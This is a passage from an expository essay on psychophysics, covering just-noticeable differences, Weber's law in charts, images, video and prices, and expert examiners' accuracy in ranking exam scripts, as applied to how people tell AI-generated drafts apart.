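where *g* is now the left draft's advantage in quality and *c* is the reader's leaning towards the left. Suppose *c* is 0.5, so that the reader picks the left draft in 69% of identical pairs. With a gap of one JND, this reader will be right 88% of the time when the better draft is on the left and 57% when it is on the right. The average is 72%, so the bias looks like slightly poorer discrimination. Catch pairs and a balanced order make it possible to separate the two.

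### Turning picks into units of difference

Image-quality researchers usually have no natural scale for how bad a picture looks, so they construct one from people's choices. Observers see pairs of versions of the same image and pick the better one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, convert the proportion of wins, *p*, into a distance with Thurstone's model:

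distance = Φ⁻¹(*p*) / 0.674.

Dividing by 0.674 makes a 75% win rate equal to one unit.

In a worked example by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, observers compare three conditions 30 times per pair. The best beats the middle one 23 times, which puts them 1.1 units apart, and the middle one beats the worst 27 times, which puts them 1.9 units apart. The best beats the worst all 30 times. Taken alone, that result gives an infinite distance, but the two smaller steps add up to about 3 units, and 30 wins out of 30 would be unsurprising at that distance. The method therefore finds the positions that make all the results together most probable. It needs pairs that people sometimes confuse, since unanimous answers contain little information about distance.

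Many researchers call these units JNDs. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk prefer "just-objectionable differences", because two images can be equally far from perfect and still look different, for example if one is blurred and the other grainy. If observers split evenly between the two, the scale puts them zero units apart, even though the difference is easy to see. In the terms used for letters, the scale measures the quality gap and ignores the surface difference.

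The video study *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026) uses the same units. It scores the undistorted video at 10 and counts down from there, so films and screen brightnesses that observers never compared directly share a reference point.

This method could be applied to AI drafts, and its units would resemble those used in a laboratory. But pooled scores have the ambiguity that Si found in group choices, because Thurstone's model treats disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person as the same noise. Measuring an individual's threshold requires analysing that person's repeated choices.

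### What letters and plans lack

An experimenter can make a weight 2 g heavier but has no equivalent way to make a letter slightly worse. Similarity scores computed from the wording measure only surface differences. Experimenters usually plant a known number of defects instead, such as wrong dates or missing steps, and treat that number as the size of the difference.

This method works, but it has limits. Two misspelt street names are not twice as bad as one in the way that 2 g is twice 1 g, and neither is comparable to a wrong moving-out date. The resulting threshold applies only to the kind of defect planted. Readers who know there are errors to find will also read differently from a tenant who just wants to send a letter.

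Preference has no correct answer to score against. Researchers can use an external one, such as the mark that examiners gave a script, or set a target, such as a list of facts that a letter has to include. A target changes the question from "Which do you prefer?" to "Which meets the target?", and the two can have different thresholds. An external mark can also be wrong. If the mark identifies the better of two close drafts 80% of the time, and a reader does so 90% of the time, they will agree on only 74% of pairs when their errors are independent. The reader would appear to fall just below a 75% threshold, despite being more accurate than the mark.

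It is also hard to test a reader on the same texts repeatedly. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment in which four people did more than 2,000 same–different tests with purified water and faintly salty water. A reader could not judge the same two letters afresh 2,000 times, because after finding a wrong date in one of them, they would remember where it was.

The substitute is to show each pair a second time some days later, with the order reversed, as with the tenant's letters. This method needs no correct answer, so it suits preferences. It also exposes position habits, because a reader who always picks the left-hand draft will choose a different draft each time a pair is repeated.

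Consistency is a less sensitive measure than accuracy. If a reader sees the same two drafts twice and picks a given one with probability *p* each time, independently and without position bias, the two picks agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 75%, the usual threshold, the picks agree 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When *p* is 55%, they agree 50.5% of the time, which is practically indistinguishable from guessing. About 64 repeated pairs are needed for an agreement rate of 62.5% to be two standard errors above chance. Agreement can also be inflated if the reader remembers the earlier pick or has an irrelevant but stable habit, such as choosing the longer letter. Consistent picks show that something about the drafts determines the choice, but not that it is their quality.

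### An illustrative design

The design and results below are invented to show how these pieces fit together. One reader compares pairs of 150-word letters, each pair with a fact sheet, and picks the more accurate letter. One letter in each pair has no planted errors, and the other has 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, each contradicting the fact sheet.

The reader makes 40 judgments at each of five levels, 200 in all. At each of the four levels with errors, the reader sees 20 different pairs, then sees them again on another day with the order reversed. The 40 pairs with no errors are the catch pairs. Each letter takes over half a minute to read, so the whole test takes more than three hours, spread over several sessions.

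| Planted errors | Result | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (catch pairs) | left letter picked 22 times of 40 | 55% | 7.9 points |
| 1 | clean letter picked 24 times of 40 | 60% | 7.7 points |
| 2 | clean letter picked 28 times of 40 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | clean letter picked 34 times of 40 | 85% | 5.6 points |
| 8 | clean letter picked 38 times of 40 | 95% | 3.4 points |

The standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 75% correct with 40 judgments, it is √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or about 7 percentage points. A reader whose true rate at a given level is 75% could easily score anywhere from 62% to 88%. Halving the error would take 160 judgments per level.

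The catch pairs show no strong bias to the left, although 40 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate one. A straight line from 70% at 2 errors to 85% at 4 crosses 75% at about 2.7 errors, which is the estimated threshold. A logistic curve fitted to all four levels, starting from 50% at no errors, also gives 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.0. If the reader gives a wrong answer 3% of the time regardless of the letters, adding that lapse rate to the curve lowers the threshold to about 2.3.

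The interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 40 judgments at a level were independent. A pair whose errors are easy to spot will tend to be judged correctly both times it is shown. If the answers from the two showings have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error at 75% rises from 6.8 to 8.4 points.

What the 2.7 measures is also debatable. Suppose the reader has a 24% chance of spotting each error and guesses after spotting none. The expected scores are then 62%, 71%, 83% and 94%, which fit the invented results about as well as the logistic curve does. The threshold would then reflect how thoroughly the reader checks, not how well they can judge that a letter with a spotted error is worse. More time or a better checklist might lower it.

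### One reader or forty

Three hours of judgments is a lot to ask of one reader, so an experimenter may instead pool a few judgments from each of many readers. If readers differ, the pooled curve can be flatter than any individual's. Suppose half the readers have a threshold of 1 error and half a threshold of 4. Together they score 66%, 77%, 87% and 95% at the four levels, and the pooled curve crosses 75% at 1.8 errors, a threshold that no reader in the group has. A single reader with that threshold would score 92% at 4 errors and 99% at 8, so an analyst who assumed one common threshold might attribute the group's lower scores to lapses of attention. Differences in bias also flatten a pooled curve, because each reader's curve has its midpoint in a different place.

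Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. Mezzetti and colleagues note that an ordinary fit to pooled answers doesn't distinguish variation within a person from variation between people, which produces invalid standard errors. They recommend models that estimate a curve for each person and the spread of curves across the group. In one of the experiments they reanalysed, nine people each compared the speed of a moving surface by touch in 560 trials, 40 for each combination of speed and vibration.

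When each person gives fewer answers, hierarchical models can use the group's data to improve each individual's estimate. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* uses this approach for a task in which people judge whether a series of tones is faster than their own heartbeat. The approach would also suit letters, but with five judgments from each of forty readers, the individual estimates would still mostly reflect the group. To find out whether a particular tenant can tell two drafts apart, the experimenter needs many judgments from that tenant.

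## Whether Weber's law extends to images, charts, prices and text

A threshold measured on one set of letters applies only to letters of similar length and quality, unless some rule predicts how the threshold changes with them. Weber's law is such a rule for weights, since the JND at 250 g can be roughly predicted from the JND at 100 g. If complex material followed a similar law, a few measurements would be enough to estimate thresholds for many cases. Some of the most direct tests use scatterplots, which show each item in a dataset as a dot.

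### Correlation in scatterplots

In a scatterplot, the correlation *r* is 0 when the dots show no linear trend and 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 observers two scatterplots of 100 dots side by side and asked which was more highly correlated. Each correct answer reduced the difference in *r* by 0.01 and each wrong answer increased it by 0.03, so the difference settled at the level where observers were right 75% of the time. Every trial used new dots, so observers could not rely on remembering a pattern.

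The JND fell as the correlation rose, from about 0.19 at *r* = 0.3 to 0.07 at *r* = 0.8. A straight line fitted the average JNDs well, with an R² of 0.97:

JND = *k* (1/*b* − *r*),

where *r* is the midpoint of the two correlations compared. Rensink and Baldridge's final estimates were *k* = 0.24 and *b* = 0.907. The equation has the form of Weber's law, but the magnitude is not *r* itself. It is the distance from *r* up to 1/*b*, or 1.10, a point slightly beyond perfect correlation. The Weber fraction is *k*, and at 24% it is well above the 2% to 8% that Rensink and Baldridge give as typical of simple properties such as length.

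Any falling straight line can be written in the form of Weber's law by measuring from the point where the line reaches zero. Weight has a fixed zero, so an experimenter can't choose where to measure from. The good fit here therefore shows only that the JND falls in a straight line, which is less than a good fit would show for weight.

A second task gives independent support. The same observers adjusted a scatterplot until its correlation looked halfway between those of two others. If every JND is an equal step in sensation, as Fechner assumed, adding up the JNDs puts the perceived halfway point between 0 and 1 at *r* = 0.77. The curve that best fitted the observers' adjustments puts it at 0.74, so Fechner's assumption did fairly well here, although Stevens had found that it failed for other sensations. The older proposal that people perceive *r*² puts the halfway point at 0.71. It also fitted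 the averages closely, but it fitted individual observers much worse.

### Other charts, and a dispute about the fit

Harrison, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber's Law*, repeated the scatterplot test online with 88 people and again found a nearly straight line. They then recruited 1,687 people to compare correlations in nine types of chart, with base correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. Each type was tested with both positive and negative correlations, for 18 combinations. The JNDs below come from some of their fitted lines, with the sign of negative correlations ignored.

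| Chart | Weber fraction | JND at 0.3 | JND at 0.8 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot, positive | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Parallel coordinates, negative | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Stacked bars, negative | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Parallel coordinates, positive | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Line chart, positive | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

A parallel coordinates chart draws each item as a line between two vertical axes. People judged negative correlations, where the lines cross, about as precisely as in a scatterplot, but they needed more than twice the difference to tell positive correlations apart. Every chart showed correlation, so the threshold depends on how the chart presents it. How easily people notice a change in an AI system's plan probably also depends on whether the system presents it as a table or as three paragraphs.

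Harrison and colleagues concluded that all nine chart types follow Weber's law, but they had left out six of the 18 combinations of chart type and correlation direction. In those six, more than a fifth of the JNDs were at or above 0.45, the value their staircase procedure gives for someone who guesses every time. The fitted values also varied between their experiments. For scatterplots with positive correlations, the fitted JND at a correlation of 0.8 was 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second.

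Kay and Heer (2015), in *Beyond Weber's Law*, reanalysed the data and objected to the high R² values because Harrison and colleagues, like Rensink and Baldridge, had averaged people's JNDs before fitting a line. An R² of 0.98 therefore shows that the line predicts the averages well, but not how well it predicts any one person's threshold.

When Kay and Heer fitted the individual JNDs, the straight line fitted poorly. The JNDs varied little at high correlations and widely at low ones, and the line could predict negative JNDs, which are impossible. A model in which the logarithm of the JND falls linearly with *r* fitted much better. In that model, each increase of 0.1 in *r* multiplies the JND by the same factor, so the JND is not the constant fraction of stimulus magnitude that Weber's law requires.

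Kay and Heer's comparison changes both the shape of the curve and how individuals scatter around it. They also tried a straight line whose scatter varied with *r*, and it still fitted worse than the logarithmic model. But this version assumed symmetrical scatter, and the real scatter was skewed, so the straight line may not be the only reason for the worse fit.

Between *r* = 0.3 and 0.8, the straight line and the logarithmic curve are hard to tell apart. If both pass through the scatterplot values in the table, the line gives a JND of about 0.08 at the midpoint, *r* = 0.55, and the curve gives about 0.06. At *r* = 0.1, outside the tested range, the line gives 0.15 and the curve 0.20. Either model would do for interpolating between measured cases, but neither is safe for predicting cases outside the range, and such predictions are the main reason for wanting a law.

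Both sides accept that the JND falls as correlation rises, and the cause may lie in the images. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduced each scatterplot to about 1,000 statistics of the kind that early stages of human vision may extract, such as how strongly edges run in each direction. They trained a simple linear classifier to pick the more correlated of two plots from these statistics alone. Its training used no human answers, but its JNDs fell in the same way as correlation rose, and were within or right next to the 95% confidence intervals of the human averages at all six base correlations. It did not reproduce the spread between people. A Weber-like pattern can therefore appear without any scale of sensation, if differences between high correlations are easier to detect in the image itself.

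Reda and colleagues also doubt that ways of presenting data have a fixed ranking. In two experiments they describe, people looked for the odd one out among several coloured maps. A rainbow colour scale worked best when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, and a single-colour scale when it differed in one local feature. So even for one type of image, a threshold measured for one kind of difference may not apply to another kind.

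### Compressed images and video

Experimenters can make an image slightly worse by adjusting its compression, but they have no comparable setting for letters. For the MCL-JCI dataset, described in *Statistical Study on Perceived JPEG Image Quality via MCL-JCI Dataset Construction*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2015) made 100 JPEG versions of each of 50 photographs, and 30 people examined each set. According to the summary in *SUR-FeatNet* (2020), people could distinguish only five to seven levels of quality. Someone choosing among all 100 versions would mostly be choosing between images that look the same.

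For *VideoSet*, Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues (2017) ran a larger study with about 800 students in Shenzhen. They compressed 220 five-second clips, each at four resolutions, to 51 levels. Viewers watched two versions in turn and said whether they noticed a difference. A search procedure narrowed down each viewer's first threshold, the level at which they first noticed a difference from the original. The search for the second threshold started from a new reference, the level at which 25% of viewers had noticed a difference from the original.

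This convention is based on the share of people who notice a difference, whereas the one used for weights and scatterplots sets one JND at 75% correct answers. If a quarter of viewers notice a difference and the rest guess, 62.5% of their forced-choice answers will be correct on average, which is less than one JND by the 75% definition.

Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of Weber's law, though the study wasn't designed to test it. The compression setting is logarithmic, so every six steps double how coarsely the software rounds the picture data. If viewers needed a constant percentage increase in coarseness to notice a difference, successive thresholds would be evenly spaced on this scale. In a clip of a dinner table, 25% of viewers noticed a difference at levels 19, 22 and 27, which are gaps of 3 and 5 steps. In a clip of a drive through a tunnel, the levels were 25, 36 and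 38, and the gaps of 11 and 2 steps correspond to increases in coarseness of about 256% and 26%.

Two clips with about 30 viewers each are too little evidence to settle whether the fraction is constant, but they show no sign that it is. One likely reason is that the kind of damage changes. Wang and colleagues report that the first threshold mostly reflects slight blur, while the later ones reflect visible blocks. Fast motion in the tunnel clip also hides defects from some viewers more than others.

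How images are presented also affects how small a difference people can notice. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, used the 75% convention and collected about 440,000 answers online. People compared two compressed versions of a picture and picked the more distorted one. In one condition they saw the images as they were and could switch to the original. In the other, the experimenters enlarged the images, doubled their differences from the original and made each image flicker against it. This roughly halved the distortion needed for 75% correct answers. It made surface differences easier to see without changing the images people would actually use, as software that highlights changed words does for text.

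The experiment included catch pairs of identical images, for which participants tended to answer "right". This tendency disappeared after the researchers discarded answer sets with under 70% correct on very easy pairs, which made up nearly half of the total. It came from people who were not doing the task properly.

Ratings are less sensitive than direct comparisons. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?* (Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues, 2026), 20 people scored compressed videos against the originals from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no perceptible difference. At the first threshold, a quarter of viewers should notice a difference. If they scored the video 4 and everyone else scored it 5, the average would be 4.75. The actual average was 4.79, but the difference from the original was statistically significant for only about 11% of the videos.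 Asking 20 people to rate two AI drafts out of five could likewise miss a difference that some of them would notice side by side.

### AI-generated images and multimodal models

In *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) had 459 participants judge images compressed by neural networks and measured the quality in JNDs. Most of the 15 automatic quality scores they tested overrated these images relative to images compressed by older methods. An automatic score that matches human judgment for one kind of defect may therefore fail when a new kind appears.

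These were photographs that a network had compressed. Research on AI-generated pictures has often tested whether people can tell them from photographs. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real ones, and accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people judging portraits did only slightly better than chance. As with AI writing, neither result is a threshold for choosing between two AI outputs.

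AI models that accept images also have just-noticeable differences. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested such models on more than 489,000 images, most of them altered versions of about 21,500 originals. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, were much worse than people at noticing changes.

In a pilot test of 16 smaller or openly available models, Chen and colleagues changed the contrast of 50 photographs in small steps and measured how much each model's answers varied. The models were sometimes less sensitive than people and sometimes more. At the top of the range, people noticed a change of about 1.4 steps, but nine of the models gave almost the same answers across ten steps. At the bottom, people noticed no change across five steps, while one small model's answers varied a great deal. These models date from 2024 and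 early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a model that is more sensitive than people is no more useful for predicting what they notice than one that is less sensitive. Reda and colleagues' classifier came close to human thresholds, but only on one task and one type of chart.

### Numbers and prices

*MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, lists number among the dimensions that follow Weber's law. The law makes sense when people judge number by eye, such as which of two crowds is larger. But anyone who can read can tell a printed price of $120 from one of $125, so if a fixed saving has less effect at a higher price, the reason can't be that people fail to detect it.

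A fixed saving seems to have less effect when the price is higher. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, with the chance to save $5 on the calculator by driving 20 minutes to another shop. 68% said they would go when the calculator cost $15, but only 29% when it cost $125. The jacket's price also changed, so the total bill was $140 in both versions, and the consequences of driving were the same, $5 saved for 20 minutes on the road.

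The saving was 33% of the calculator's price in one version and 4% in the other. People may have a Weber-like sense of money, in which $5 feels smaller next to $125. Or they may reason about percentages, perhaps because they have learned that a third off is a good deal and 4% off is not. Both explanations predict the same result because Weber's law is itself a rule about percentages.

The $5 saving was 3.6% of the $140 total in both versions, so people must have compared it with the price of the calculator alone. This counts somewhat against the first explanation, because a law of sensation does not specify which price to use. Asking each person the same question several times would be a better test, since people should sometimes change their answer if their sense of money is noisy, but not if they follow a fixed rule about percentages. Tversky and Kahneman put each version to a different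 group, so their result can't show whether individuals would change their answers.

When choosing between two AI-generated plans for a $50,000 renovation, a person who ignores a $200 difference may have seen it and decided it was too small to matter. That choice reflects their judgment, even if a different judgment would have served them better, whereas a person who didn't notice the difference made no judgment about it.

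### What the magnitude would be for text

None of the experiments on charts, images or prices provides a Weber fraction for text. To measure one, an experimenter would first have to decide which quantity in text corresponds to weight in grams in a weight-lifting experiment.

Length is the easiest candidate for Weber's law in text, because readers can compare the lengths of two letters by eye much as Weber's participants compared two lines. But length is a surface difference, and a longer letter may be worse. The number of ideas is closer to what matters. Readers can count six recommendations in a numbered list exactly, so Weber's law might apply only when the ideas are scattered through paragraphs and readers have to estimate their number.

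The tenant cares about overall quality, which has no natural zero. In Thurstone's model, predicted choices depend only on differences in quality, so adding 10 to every letter's quality changes the ratios but not the choices. Two letters of quality 5 and 6 differ by 20% of the lower value, but after adding 10 to each, they differ by less than 7%. Weber's law therefore has no definite meaning on this scale. The scale also makes every JND the same size by construction, so it can't be used to test whether the JND grows with quality. Rensink and Baldridge avoided this problem by studying correlation in scatterplots, which can be calculated without asking anyone how the plots look.

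A checklist gives text a similar outside measure, but the magnitude could be either the number of items present or the number missing. Suppose a letter should contain 20 facts. One pair of letters has 4 and 5 of them, and another pair has 18 and 19. If the magnitude is the number present, the differences are 25% and about 6%, so Weber's law predicts that the second pair is harder to rank. If it is the number missing, the first pair lacks 16 and 15 facts and the second lacks 2 and 1, so the second pair should be easier.

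As AI drafts improve, the same small quality gap could become either easier or harder to see. The evidence from charts and video is mixed. People judged correlation in charts most precisely when it was nearly perfect. With video, their judgments varied most at the first threshold, where the picture was closest to the original.

Planting errors in text would allow a proper test of Weber's law. The illustrative design for 150-word letters always compared a letter with errors to a clean one, so its starting magnitude was zero. Taken literally, Weber's law then predicts a JND of zero, meaning that readers would notice any error. A test needs several starting magnitudes, such as long reports with 4, 16 and 64 errors, each paired with a report that has more. An AI system could write new reports for every trial, as a computer drew new dots for the scatterplots, but someone would have to check the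 number of errors.

The JND could plausibly follow at least three rules: it could be a fixed number of errors, grow in proportion to the number of errors, as Weber's law says, or grow more slowly. It would grow more slowly if, for example, a reader has a 24% chance of spotting each error and picks the report in which they spotted fewer, guessing if the counts are equal. The noise in the number spotted then grows roughly with the square root of the number of errors, and so does the JND. The table gives the extra errors needed for 75% correct choices under each rule, with the fixed and proportional rules set to match the square-root rule at the first starting point.

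| Errors in the better report | Fixed number | Counting spotted errors | Weber's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 14 | 72 |

In the terms Worsley and colleagues used for animals, the three columns have exponents of 0, about ½ and 1. At 64 errors, they differ enough that even a fairly small experiment could distinguish them. None of these experiments tests the separate prediction that readers, judging by their own standard of a good letter, need a proportionally larger quality gap to rank two good letters than two poor ones.

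## Expert examiners ranking exam scripts of similar quality

Exam marks provide an outside scale that letters lack. An exam script is one candidate's written answers to one paper, and an examiner gives it a total mark by following a mark scheme. Researchers can remove the marks, ask other examiners which of two scripts is better, and plot their accuracy against the difference in marks. These experiments directly test how finely people can rank complex written work, because expert judges compare the quality of long texts.

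### Ranking scripts with the marks removed

In *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, Gill and Bramley (2008) ran such a test at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation within the University of Cambridge. They published a journal version in 2013. They wanted to check an assumption behind the grading of A-levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18. To set the boundary between two grades, senior examiners meet and read scripts with a range of marks. They agree on the lowest mark that clearly deserves the higher grade and the highest mark that clearly doesn't. These two marks differed by 3 for a History paper and 6 for a Physics paper, which suggests that examiners can distinguish scripts only a few marks apart, although they can see the marks at these meetings.

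Gill and Bramley recruited five senior examiners for each subject, all of whom had taken part in the grading meeting for that paper. The researchers erased the marks from scanned scripts and planned 90 pairs for each examiner. The 450 pairs in each subject included 75 at each difference of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 marks, and 25 at each difference of 12, 14 and 16. No examiner saw the same script twice, so none could rely on memory of an earlier comparison. The examiners had two days, had to pick one script from every pair, and were told to judge overall quality quickly without re-marking. In History they ran out of time and finished only 413 pairs, even with a sixth examiner's help.

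Examiners ordered 77.8% of the Physics pairs and 66.1% of the History pairs the same way as the original marks. In Physics, agreement rose fairly steadily with the difference in marks. It was below 75% at 4 marks and reached 80% at 6, so the JND was between 4 and 6 marks. It stayed above 80% from 8 to 12 marks, despite small dips at 10 and 12. Grade B on the Physics paper covered 7 marks, so two scripts had to differ by more than half a grade before experts picked the higher-marked one three times out of four.

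The History results were much less regular. Accuracy rose from 44% for scripts 2 marks apart to 75% at 4 marks, fell at each step to 60% at 12 marks, then rose to 86% at 16. Gill and Bramley called the pattern inexplicable.

### How much of the History pattern could be chance

Gill and Bramley estimated that each extra mark of difference between two scripts multiplied the odds of a correct choice in History by 1.082. The last column below gives values from a smooth curve with that slope and the same overall accuracy of 66%. The standard errors assume that the missing comparisons were spread evenly across the mark differences.

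| Difference in marks | Correct in History | Standard error | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 6 points | 57% |
| 4 | 75% | 5 points | 60% |
| 12 | 60% | 10 points | 74% |
| 16 | 86% | 7 points | 80% |

Sampling error could easily account for the results at 12 and 16 marks, where each percentage is based on about 23 comparisons. The 44% at 2 marks is consistent with guessing. The jump between 2 and 4 marks is harder to attribute to sampling error, because the two results differ by about four standard errors. In Gill and Bramley's test, a smooth curve also fitted the History data badly.

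The real uncertainty is larger than these standard errors indicate, because up to five examiners could see the same script, so one script with an unusually generous mark could produce several "wrong" answers. That might explain part of the jump, though nobody has shown that it does.

The smooth curve reaches 75% at a difference of 12 or 13 marks, almost the width of two grades. This threshold is rough because the curve fits poorly, but a later experiment with Sociology scripts suggests a similar figure. *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating* (Benton, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) reports the choices of five judges on 289 pairs of scripts from papers worth 75 marks. Leaving out ties, the judges chose the higher-marked script in 60% of pairs that were 1 to 5 marks apart, 69% of those 6 to 10 apart and 75% of those 11 to 15 apart. Their task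 was slightly harder than the one in History because each pair combined scripts from two different papers, and the judges' choices implied that one paper was about 2.6 marks harder than the other.

### Scripts that official grading treats as different

The blind examiners often misordered pairs of scripts whose differences the grading meetings had treated as clear. They got one pair in five wrong in Physics and, judging by the results at 2 and 4 marks, at least one in four in History.

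Gill and Bramley had already found something similar in data from exercises in which examiners ranked scripts in sets of ten. When two scripts differed by a number of marks that grading meetings had treated as distinguishable, examiners put them in the same order as the marks only about 60 to 65% of the time. The pairs were not independent, because they came from the same rankings, and there were few pairs at some mark differences. The 2008 experiment was designed to avoid both problems.

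Two other studies that Gill and Bramley describe gave even weaker results. In 2005 Forster asked examiners to compare scripts near grade boundaries in English, Business Studies and Geography. Only one of the six resulting rankings correlated significantly with the marks. Accuracy was barely above chance even at the largest difference, which was only four marks.

In 2005, Baird and Dhillon asked examiners in English and Physics to rank 14 scripts from around a grade boundary, two on each of seven consecutive marks. Few of the rankings correlated significantly with the marks. Of the 91 pairs in such a set, 67 are no more than 3 marks apart. If the JND is 4 to 6 marks, as in Gill and Bramley's Physics test, most pairs differed by less than the JND, so weak correlations are to be expected. They don't show that the examiners would have failed with a wider range of scripts.

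Gill and Bramley also asked their examiners to give each script a grade. The examiners chose the official grade for 39% of History scripts and 25% of Physics scripts, although they had helped to set the grade boundaries. These figures cannot be compared directly with the pairwise ones, because a guess among six grades is less likely to be right than a guess between two scripts. But one Physics examiner gave the official grade to only 6% of scripts and still ordered 87% of pairs correctly, which shows that someone can tell which of two texts is better without accurately judging how good either one is.

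### Whether examiners knew when they were guessing

After each comparison, the examiners rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

| Confidence in the choice | Correct in History | Correct in Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| Fairly confident | 60.5% | 73.0% |
| Very confident | 74.6% | 87.9% |

High confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in both subjects. The difference in accuracy between the lower two confidence levels was small in Physics, and History examiners chose "not confident" too rarely for a reliable comparison. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy when comparing the two subjects, since the History examiners were more confident on average than the Physics examiners but less accurate.

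In Gill and Bramley's statistical model for Physics, a larger difference in marks improved accuracy when examiners were very confident but barely helped when they were not confident. For an examiner of average accuracy, the model's coefficients imply that very confident choices agreed with the marks only about 66% of the time when scripts were 2 marks apart, rising to 93% at 8 marks. For choices made without confidence, the figures were 70% and 76%.

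*The Complexity of Assessing Student Work* examined the feeling of difficulty more closely.

In this 2017 study of comparative judgment, 49 judges compared school essays and 13 compared pages from art portfolios, rating the difficulty of each comparison. The Bradley–Terry model was used to combine all the picks into a final ranking, and about a fifth of individual decisions went against it. Judges found those decisions harder than the others, however far apart the two works were in the ranking. But the distance between the works and whether the decision matched the ranking together explained only 9 to 15% of the variation in the difficulty ratings, so perceived difficulty is a weak sign of a near-tie.

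The same study describes a choice between two nearly equal works as a gamble, but does not specify how much they must differ in quality before choosing the worse one counts as a mistake. Any boundary would be a convention, like the 75% threshold.

### Whether the marks are at fault

Marks contain errors too, so an accurate examiner can appear inaccurate when judged against them. The risk is greatest for essays, such as those in the History paper. Examiners mark long answers less reliably than short ones, as Holmes, Black and Morin note in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for England's exam regulator.

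Suppose the marks order a share *m* of close pairs correctly, an examiner orders a share *e* correctly, and their errors are independent. They will then agree on a share

*me* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*)

of pairs. Take an agreement rate of 62.5%, the middle of the range in the earlier ranking exercises. If the marks were perfect, the examiners were right 62.5% of the time. If the marks were only as accurate as the examiners, both were right 75% of the time. If the marks were worse than that, the examiners were better than 75%. The size of the threshold therefore depends on whether a mark or a single comparison is the more accurate guide to quality.

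As a check on marking error, Gill and Bramley reanalysed an earlier ranking exercise using new marks from a single principal examiner. The new marks differed from the old ones, but the percentage of pairs in the "correct" order hardly changed. Baird and Dhillon limited marking error by using only scripts that the principal examiner had marked or whose marks a senior examiner agreed with. Neither precaution removes error completely, since senior examiners make mistakes too.

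*The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) used candidates' marks on other papers in the same qualification as a third source of evidence. For each pair of scripts, Gill recorded which one the judge preferred and which one had the higher mark, then calculated how strongly each result correlated with the difference between the two candidates' marks on the other papers. A result that reflects ability should correlate more strongly.

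The marks did better than the judges' picks in 16 of 20 data sets. In one comparison of English Language scripts, the correlation was 0.66 for the marks and 0.57 for the picks. In one Sociology paper, the figures were 0.39 and 0.22. The evidence is weaker than 16 out of 20 suggests, because the data sets are not independent. They come from ten exercises, and some are subsets of scripts from the same exercise. The marks did better in eight of the ten exercises.

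The comparison is also biased. Marks on one paper may predict marks on another partly because both reflect what mark schemes reward, while judges making an overall comparison may value something else. Bramley's editorial in *Research Matters* (2022) leaves open whether marks contain less random error or are just better at predicting other marks. Testing how well marks and judges' comparisons each predict judges' picks on a second paper would help to settle this.

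If marks are at least as accurate as single comparisons on close pairs, the earlier agreement rate of 62.5% implies that examiners were right between 62.5% and 75% of the time. For Physics scripts 6 marks apart, 80% agreement implies an accuracy between 80% and 89%. These ranges assume independent errors. If markers and judges share a bias, such as a preference for fluent prose, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and examiners' true accuracy could be lower. Unreliable marks could make examiners look somewhat worse than they are, but examiners are probably still not very good at ranking close scripts.

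### What carries over to AI drafts

Two scripts with similar marks can be very different. One candidate may gain 10 marks over another on one question and lose 8 on the rest, for a net difference of 2. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, the ease of that comparison is the net difference divided by the total difference, which is 2/18, or 0.11, so the comparison is hard. Two AI drafts that are identical except for one missing fact have a ratio of 1, so they can be easy to rank despite a small quality gap.

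The exam thresholds therefore can't be converted into a JND for AI drafts. They are most relevant when AI drafts differ throughout, such as two reports with different arguments, each stronger than the other in some places. For drafts that share most of their sentences, the thresholds could be too high or too low, depending on where the drafts differ.

Judges can rate two scripts differently even when both have the same total mark. In *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, Bramley altered chemistry scripts without changing their total marks. Judges tended to rate a script lower when Bramley replaced its wrong answers with blanks, although neither earns any marks. Readers may likewise see a difference in quality between two AI drafts that score the same on a checklist.

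Examiners appeared to make fine distinctions in grading meetings, where they could see the marks and confer, but they made much coarser ones when they judged unmarked scripts alone. Similarly, if an interface shows a quality score beside each AI draft, users' agreement about which is best may reflect the score more than their reading of the drafts.

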